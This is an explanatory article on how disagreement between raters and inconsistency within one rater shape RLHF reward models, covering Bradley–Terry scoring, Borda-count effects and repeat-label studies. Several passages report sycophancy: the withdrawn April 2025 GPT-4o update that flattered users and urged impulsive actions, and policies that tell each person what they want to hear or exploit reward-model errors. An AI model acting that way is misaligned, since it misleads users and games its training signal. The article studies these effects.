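# Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one rater in AI feedback training

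## How human judgments train a model, and how they come to contradict each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers ask people which answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. The method is most useful where nobody can write a program to check whether an answer is good, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or whether advice to a worried parent has the right tone. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

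Those judgments often contradict each other. Raters, the people whose judgments developers use in training, may disagree about which of two answers is better because they hold different views, and each would make the same choice again next month. A single rater may also be inconsistent, choosing one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, or switching when somebody rephrases the question. Most training data doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater.

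Suppose Ana favours nuclear power, Ben opposes it, and each asks a chatbot whether their country should build more nuclear plants. Answer A argues for building them, and answer B argues against. Answer C is balanced, setting out the considerations on each side, and would go to both Ana and Ben. All three are factually accurate, so fact-checking could not settle the matter. Ana prefers A to B, and Ben prefers B to A.

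### From a label to a trained model

Later papers treat OpenAI's version of RLHF as standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next word of internet text. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts (the text that a person sends to the model), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. About 13,000 prompts were enough to produce a model that answered in roughly the right manner.

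After writing answers, the contractors ranked them. For each prompt drawn from a second set of about 33,000, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields six to 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison gives one label, which records which of the two answers the contractor preferred. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how highly raters would rate the answer. The reward model is used instead of human raters during training because people are too slow to judge every answer that a model tries out.

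The last step is to train the policy, the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a policy optimized too hard for the score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. They used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. At this stage the raters influence the policy only through the reward model, so the effect of their contradictions depends on how the reward model has handled them.

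Developers have since added other sources of reward, such as automatic checks in mathematics and labels that AI systems produce. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the newest models still comes from people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. A question like Ana's falls in these areas, since no automatic check could mark the answer right or wrong.

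### What the reward model makes of a contradiction

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. Nearly all of them use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the equivalent form 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%.

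Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each label, it calculates the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. A label for A therefore raises r(A) and lowers r(B), with a larger adjustment when the predicted probability of that choice was lower. A label for B does the opposite. If the model were trained only on labels for this one pair, the gap between the scores would settle where the predicted probability of choosing A matched A's share of the labels. With 73 labels in 100 for A, A would end up about one point ahead.

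The formula attributes the other 27 to chance. It assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one score, the same for every rater on every day, and that each label is like the toss of a weighted coin whose weighting depends on the gap between the two scores. Contradictions are therefore common when two answers are close in quality and rare when they are far apart. This is a fair description of tired people comparing two nearly equal summaries of a news article, but a poor one of Ana and Ben, who are not choosing at random. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

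In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call what the formula leaves out "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model as input. The rater's identity is hidden context, because developers usually pool the labels anonymously. So is the day of the week, if raters are harsher on Fridays, and so is a passing lapse of attention. The definition is deliberately wide enough to cover both Ana's settled opinion and another rater's bad morning.

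### Who the raters are

The word "rater" covers people in quite different positions, and the position affects which contradictions turn up in the data.

Some raters are paid annotators who judge answers to other people's questions. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test page, and about 40 contractors judged the answers. The contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about unclear cases in a shared chat room. They had to infer what the customer had wanted. An annotator who receives Ana's question never meets Ana, and her label reflects the instructions, her guess about what Ana wanted and her own view of nuclear power.

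Other annotators write the prompt themselves and then judge the reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data this way at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A crowdworker wrote a message on any topic, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, in the hope that diverse judgments would be worth as much as a smaller set of carefully checked ones. A worker in this setup judges replies to her own question, and the question might well give away her view. Lambert's textbook credits John Schulman, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, with inspiring the question of whether the same person should do both jobs, given the danger of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people who need correction or qualification).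 But splitting the jobs is hardly practical in a conversation of several turns, which has to continue in real time and would have to wait for somebody else to judge each reply.

Ordinary users also judge answers by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. They are unpaid, have no instructions, and usually see one answer rather than two. They asked their question because they wanted something, and their clicks express only their own opinions. Many companies use these clicks only to compare models, but clicks can also enter training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

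### How often labels conflict

The contractors who labeled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, whereas random choices would agree on 50%. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group that had not taken the screening test. Bai and colleagues found agreement of about 63% between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, which they called poor.

Part of the conflict comes from the question raters have to answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that when crowdworkers gave a single overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. An overall preference requires raters to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the weights they use vary. These percentages don't show whether the weights vary from person to person or within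 the same person from one hour to the next.

Random mistakes and consistent differences of opinion can produce the same agreement rate. In a team whose members all share the same ranking of answers but each slip at random on 16% of comparisons, two members will agree about 73% of the time. Two members will also agree about 73% of the time in a team that never slips but is unanimous on only 46% of comparisons and splits into two equal, fixed camps on the other 54%. Looking at individual comparisons would not have helped Ouyang and colleagues much, because most had been labelled by only one contractor to limit costs.

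Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. In a passage about people with diverse preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues for "high intra-annotator disagreement", which would mean that annotators contradict themselves. The 63% figure compares different people with each other, so Siththaranjan and colleagues presumably meant "inter-annotator".

### One even split, three origins

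If the nuclear question has four labels, two for answer A and two for answer B, the split could have come about in at least three ways.

| Who judged | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, both firm | Ana: A | Ben: B | Ana: A | Ben: B |
| One undecided person, on four days | A | B | B | A |
| One person swayed by the wording | asked about carbon emissions: A | asked about radioactive waste: B | asked about carbon emissions: A | asked about radioactive waste: B |

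Without the names, dates and wording, every row shows two judgments for A and two for B. The formula therefore gives A and B equal scores in all three cases, as though everyone thought the answers were equally good. That may be about right for the undecided person, but it is wrong for Ana and Ben, who each see a large difference between the answers.

The wording that sways a person is in the prompt, which is part of the reward model's input. With enough such labels, the reward model can learn to score A higher whenever a question mentions emissions and B higher whenever a question mentions waste, even though the person has no settled preference between the two. The labels look like noise to someone counting them, but they contain a regular pattern that the policy can learn to exploit.

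Ghafouri and colleagues found both sorts of inconsistency in existing datasets where people score exchanges from 0 to 100. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. Another rater scored the harmfulness of two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0, though the researchers treat the two as equivalent in meaning. These are among the most striking cases in the paper, so they are weak evidence of how common such swings are. Raters may also be more consistent when they choose between two answers than when they score on a scale.

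Developers could reduce the problem by recording how sure a rater is, but this information tends to be lost. Bai and colleagues built an interface that let crowdworkers mark the strength of a preference, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and counted all the others equally. This removes the judgments of raters who admit they are undecided. But if a rater confidently chooses A one time and B another, both labels remain, and each counts as much as one of Ana's.

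How well the policy can do depends heavily on which row of the table is true. If Ana and Ben are both firm, Ana reliably rewards A and Ben reliably rewards B, so their feedback is contradictory only as long as nobody knows who gave it. A policy that gives everyone the same answer has to compromise between them, while a policy that could tell them apart might give A to Ana and B to Ben and score well with both. If a single rater is undecided, the policy has no such difference to learn, unless something in the conversation indicates which answer that rater will choose next.

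If human feedback contradicts itself because people differ, the policy that scores best may be the one that tells each person what that person wants to hear. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o offers some evidence for this. The company withdrew an April 2025 update within days because the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the shift. This evidence is limited because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its assessment an early one. A model that is too agreeable with everybody also has not necessarily learned to treat Ana and Ben differently. Still, to agree with both of them, it would have to argue for nuclear power with Ana and against it with Ben.

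## Disagreement between raters who are each consistent

Ana and Ben, who each give the same label every time, contradict each other only when a developer puts their labels into one pool.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) defines persistent disagreement as the variance of raters' average labels for the same pair of answers. A label for answer A counts as +1 and a label for answer B as −1. If each rater judged the pair many times, Ana's labels would average +1, Ben's would average −1, and those of a rater who tosses a coin would average 0. The variance is the average squared distance of these personal averages from the pool's mean. A pool of half Anas and half Bens has a persistent disagreement of 1, the highest possible value. A pool of coin-tossers has 0, even though its labels also split evenly between A and B. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always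 choose B, the mean is 0.2 and the persistent disagreement is 0.96.

Few real raters are as consistent as Ana. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The perfectly consistent rater is a useful idealization because it separates the effect of pooling on labels from the effect of raters changing their minds.

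### Why consistent raters disagree

Ana and Ben may hold different values. If Ana cares most about the climate and Ben cares most about the waste left to later generations, learning more facts may not bring them to agree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people's values also differ over everyday requests, such as those for writing help and travel tips. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and each person chose among four answers to each of 20 requests. In a typical set, two answers leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced point, but a substantial share fell clearly to one side. An average near the middle can come from choosing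 balanced answers or from choosing each extreme about equally often.

Raters may also differ in what they know. An engineer might notice that answer A leaves out construction delays, and another rater might change her label if she learned of the omission. Two raters might also agree on values and facts but read the criterion differently. One might take "helpful" to mean giving a clear recommendation, and the other might take it to mean laying out the information the user needs to decide.

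Finally, a rater may make the same mistake every time. Somebody who wrongly believes that nuclear plants emit as much carbon as coal plants will keep rejecting A, and asking again would not expose the error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation in labels, because only systematic variation gives a model a pattern to learn. A stable mistake is systematic, so a model can learn it as readily as a value.

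Raters' demographics rarely explain these differences on their own. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive text from four datasets. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. In one of them, hateful words shifted older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, so age mattered only in combination with the text. The patterns varied considerably between datasets.

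### Separating errors from legitimate differences

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, devised a way to tell errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis according to whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

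In one item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents apiece, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the premise leaves this open, one answered "true", and one answered "false" because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. A month or more later, the annotators who had answered "true" and "false" rejected their own explanations, which left only the first label valid. The result depends heavily on who does the checking, since two other annotators accepted the explanation for "false" that its author had rejected.

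Of the 500 items, 188 had at least one label that the annotator who gave it later recognized as an error. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected as their own errors. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. Annotators still disagreed after reviewing their own labels, with an average of 1.50 different labels per item, down from 1.76.

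The share of items with errors is probably not typical, because the researchers drew the items from a collection that earlier annotators had already disagreed about. The method also catches only mistakes that people can recognize in their own work, so it would miss the false belief about carbon emissions, since the person who holds it would reread her explanation and approve it. A label that a rater retracts was not a case of consistent disagreement, because the rater would not give it again.

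### How much raters agree, and over what

Agreement between raters on comparisons varies widely across recent studies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Other studies report kappa statistics, which put chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. In *HEART* (2026), fifteen annotators who compared replies to people in emotional difficulty reached 0.673. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and several languages.

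That last figure covers only the judgments left after heavy filtering. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three closest judgments, then dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Filtering like this raises measured agreement whether the discarded labels were careless or sincere.

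Unfiltered labels show much less agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

They then read samples of these divided comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to one case. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting, such as lists and headings, played a part in 20% and 32%, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and factual mistakes and other errors in 14% and 24%. In one case with an unclear request, a user had asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program.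 One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, while the other printed the program's command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request. In a fifth of the MultiPref cases, both answers were refusals, and raters disagreed over the manner of refusing.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than raters' errors. The evidence makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the raters, and their own classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also didn't test whether a rater who preferred the longer answer would prefer it again.

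Agreement also depends on which answers raters see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but they cannot choose one if every candidate is secular. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. Raters may agree about such a set because it lacks the answers they would have disagreed about.

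### A pool can be irrational when its members are not

Collecting more labels does not make a pool of people behave like one person. Suppose three raters rank the three answers about nuclear power, where A is in favour, B is against and C is balanced. The first rater wants a firm recommendation, preferably in favour, and ranks them A, B, C. The second opposes nuclear power and ranks them B, C, A. The third prefers balance but otherwise leans towards nuclear power, and ranks them C, A, B.

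Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is circular, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this possibility in the eighteenth century. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, but the labels split two to one.

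Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, standard preference learning produces a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, that there are unlimited labels, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. The theorem covers every kind of hidden context, including the rater's identity.

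The Borda winner is not always the answer that most raters prefer. If 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though most raters prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (against) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (balanced) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

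Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but the reward model scores B highest because every rater prefers B to C. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the formula places B about 0.3 points above A, so it predicts that 42% of raters would choose A over B, when 60% do. More labels from the same raters would not correct this. A policy trained on these scores would learn to argue against nuclear power, although most of the raters prefer the case in favour.

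The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. If C never appeared, A would come first. If A and B appear equally often, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, even though no rater has changed their ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, is just as sensitive to these frequencies. In one of the paper's examples, raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

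They also describe a pool in which one group strongly favours long summaries, an equal group strongly favours short ones, and a third group mildly prefers medium length. Training ranks the medium summary first, even though long and short summaries would each give more satisfaction on average. A balanced answer on nuclear power could also rank first because both camps find it a tolerable second choice, so its ranking would not prove that many raters wanted balance.

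### What labels leave out

A label records which answer a rater prefers, but usually not how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users are from high-income families, most labels will favour answers about something else, and training will make the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a small inconvenience but withholds information that some of the others need to afford college.

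In an invented example, one student in five is low-income. Mentioning the information benefits each low-income student by 10 points and wastes attention worth 1 point for each high-income student. The average gain is 1.2 points, but four labels in five will go against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are.

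Some uses of pooled labels are still reasonable despite the theorem. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, Borda count and average benefit normally produce the same ranking. Brief lapses of attention might add noise of this kind, but stable groups with opposed interests generally do not. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be a safeguard, because it stops a small group with extreme wishes from outweighing everyone else.

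Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the nuclear example, the 60% who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Raters who did this would give the same false label every time, so they would look consistent.

### Whether to resolve disagreement or keep it

There is a practical case for resolving disagreement before training. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators' first helpfulness scores had a kappa of 0.465. The team clarified the guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear. It also kept the three of up to five scores that agreed most closely, and its vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the team dropped the tenth of samples with the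 most disagreement. The filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

A Llama 3 model trained on the remaining data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's older and much larger dataset. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the designated better answer in each pair. Some of the gain may come from newer answers and a different scoring method. RewardBench also designates one right choice for every pair, so it cannot measure what a reward model loses when its makers discard minority preferences. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between annotators come from individual preference.

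Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preserving the variety of human judgment should be a goal in its own right (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). Researchers once treated disagreement between raters as noise, and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu, Santosh and Plank ask developers to recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to release each rater's labels along with the combined result. They accept that some situations require a single decision, such as a court ruling, though a court can also publish dissenting opinions.

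Which side is right depends on why the raters disagree. Clearer instructions can settle what "helpful" means, and better information can correct a false belief, so there is little benefit in preserving those disagreements. But neither remedy may change how Ana or Ben rates. A rule that removes people who often disagree with their colleagues doesn't distinguish a misread scale from a minority view, and would remove Ben from a team of people who rate as Ana does. Having raters explain their labels and review them later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, distinguishes the two better, but each of their annotators needed about 41 hours for 500 items.

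## Inconsistency within one rater

A rater is inconsistent when they give contradictory labels to the same comparison, or to comparisons that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, a third rater, Dana, prefers answer A about nuclear power one day and answer B another, so she contradicts herself, unlike Ana and Ben. Researchers can check for inconsistency by collecting a repeat label, which is a second label from the same rater on the same comparison.

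Dana's labels could conflict for several reasons. Some of them would let an observer predict which answer she will choose, and others would not.

| Cause | Example | What would help to predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | Dana prefers A but clicks B | Very little, though tiredness makes slips more likely |
| No opinion | She has no view on nuclear power and picks either answer | Nothing, apart from habits such as picking the first answer |
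| Preference formed on the spot | Emissions come to mind one day, waste the next | Whatever brought the thought to mind, if anyone can observe it |
| Wording or order | She picks A when the question mentions emissions and B when it mentions waste | The prompt, or the layout of the page |
| Method of asking | She gives B the higher score but picks A in a direct choice | The form of the question |
| Cyclic preference | She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | Which two answers she sees |
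| Change of mind | She prefers A until she reads about construction delays | The date, or what she has read since |

A rater's inconsistency can be partly predictable. Suppose Dana picks A 90% of the time when the question mentions emissions and 10% of the time when it mentions waste, and the two wordings are equally common. Her labels then split evenly overall, so if A counts as +1 and B as −1, as in the measure of persistent disagreement, they have a variance of 1. Her average is +0.8 under one wording and −0.8 under the other, so the wording accounts for 0.64 of the variance. The other 0.36 is unpredictable to someone who knows only the wording. If she tossed a coin under both wordings, the wording would account for none of the variance.

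Prediction also depends on what information the predictor has. A reward model receives the wording but usually not the date or the form of the question, so these are hidden context for the model even though the developer knows both.

### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers seldom check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported this. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Every worker's self-agreement rate fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people cannot explain the result. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier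 annotators disagreed about, and easier texts would probably produce fewer reversals.

Raters repeated their own labels at almost the same rate, 74.5%, in a study of hate speech. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked 22 speakers of German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, twice, at least two weeks apart. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest rate is hard to explain, because random guessing would match about half of the earlier labels, and all 22 raters had passed the attention checks. The majority label for each text was more stable, staying the same 88.4% of the time. This suggests that many of the changes were particular to individual raters and cancelled out, since a shift shared by all of them would have changed the majority label too.

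In both studies people labelled single texts. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who did compare chatbot answers, were slightly less consistent.

People can be much more consistent when rules determine the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one annotator marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, when the same phrases recurred weeks or months later, classified the words identically in 99.30% of cases. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound because recurring phrases are the easiest to classify consistently.

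Self-agreement, like agreement between raters, is weak evidence about why judgments differ. Raters who have a firm view of every text but mistakenly give the opposite answer 15% of the time would agree with themselves 74.5% of the time, and so would raters who have firm views on 49% of the texts and toss a coin for the rest.

### Slips, missing opinions and opinions formed on the spot

Some contradictions are clearly mistakes. In one case from Ghafouri and colleagues, a chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored this reply 1 out of 100 once and 47 another time. The rater presumably didn't read the reply before giving it a 47. Attention checks catch some careless raters, but they don't predict which labels a generally careful rater will get wrong.

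In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many survey respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. He compared people's answers to the same political questions in successive interviews and found low correlations on several issues. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when random answers would have produced 10. Later survey research reviewed by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the spread of answers changes sharply once a survey offers "I don't know". A rater who must choose between two answers is in much the same position, so if Dana has no opinion, her choices will be random however many times she is asked.

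A rater can give unstable answers and still have views on the topic. The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations on a topic, some favoring each side, and answer according to whichever ones come to mind. Dana, for example, may care about both emissions and waste. If she chose A in 75% of contexts, she would have a real but weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

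How predictable such a preference is depends on what brings the considerations to mind. If it was a stray memory, nobody could have predicted the label. But Abercrombie and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people's judgments vary with their mood, the time of day and the weather. A user's message may reveal her mood, and a model could then benefit from detecting it.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort 44 real cases of inconsistency by cause. In each case, one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 cases to the rater having no opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in the first group, reasoning that nobody could have a preference about them.

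That reasoning is open to challenge, because a rater might well find "Hi there! How can I help you today?" friendly on one day and canned on another. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the causes from the content and could not observe them. Abercrombie and colleagues had little success with a similar exercise. Two of their experts labelled texts as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but agreed poorly (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47). The categories also did not explain how consistently the crowdworkers had labelled the texts.

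### Wording, order and the method of asking

Psychologists have known for decades that describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate changes people's choices. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person scored the two versions more than 30 points apart.

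The pairs differed in how predictably the wording changed scores. In the pair about pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, 24.2% of raters had gaps that large, and the average score fell from 79.6 under one wording to 64.7 under the other. A reward model could learn that shift. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, nearly as many raters had large gaps (22.2%), but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Individual scores moved in both directions, so the wording alone is almost no help in predicting how the next rater's score will change, though a particular rater might still react to it the same way every time. One researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between asking as a security researcher and asking as a student.

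The order in which answers appear can also sway a rater's choice. Developers can shuffle the order so that neither answer benefits overall. But unless they also record the order, an effect they could have predicted from it enters the training data as noise.

A person's preference may even depend on whether she scores the options or chooses between them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic case in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over a long shot with a bigger prize, but put a higher price on the long shot. Most reversals went in this direction, so they were predictable from the question a participant faced.

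Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same effect in feedback on chatbot answers. For 500 pairs of answers, some people scored each answer from 1 to 7, and others chose the better one or called a tie. The preference implied by the scores matched the direct choice in 40.6% of cases. In most mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other gave a preference. In 14.2% of all cases, the two methods favored opposite answers.

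Thirteen people did the scoring and a different 13 did the choosing, so the result mixes inconsistency within raters with disagreement between them. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged under both methods, and its scores and choices did not match 58% of the time. Mismatches can therefore be this frequent even when the judge stays the same, although a model's behaviour is weak evidence about people.

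The feedback method also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then compared the picks with answers from a reference model. When people chose between answers directly, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. This is relevant because annotators usually choose between two answers, while users score a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

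### Preferences that run in a circle

One person's preferences can form the same kind of circle as a majority's. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. When choosing between the first and last gambles, they found the difference in odds too large to ignore and took the better chance. Each choice follows a sensible rule, but together the choices form a circle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such circles exist, but not how common they are.

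Cyclic preferences fit the definition of inconsistency only loosely. If Dana reliably prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a repeat label on any of the three pairs will match the first, so she will look consistent. The contradiction appears only when someone tries to rank all three answers. Her labels are fully predictable from the pair she is shown, but the Bradley–Terry formula cannot reproduce them, just as it could not reproduce the majority's.

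### Whether inconsistency pushes labels in one direction

Inconsistency does more damage when it favours a particular answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it does so in judgments of harm. They used PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to chatbots and score the replies.

They first used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, as were 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM. The PRISM figure is not robust, because applying the same cut-offs to a much larger set of pairs, as an appendix does, gives 54.9%. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure involved the same prompt and the same answer. In most of the others, the rater was scoring two different answers and may have had good reason to score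 them differently.

They used another measure for the question of direction, on PluriHarms alone. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores and divided it by the variance in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as scores for unrelated requests.

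The researchers regard raters with below-median ratios as more consistent. These raters scored harm 13.19 points higher on average than the rest. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so weighting all raters equally understates harm.

They also simulated panels of five raters for each request and took the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when panels are drawn only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and 11 flip when they are drawn only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how the percentage follows from these counts.

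The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the pool, although the abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are the same size and everyone rated the same number of requests, removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

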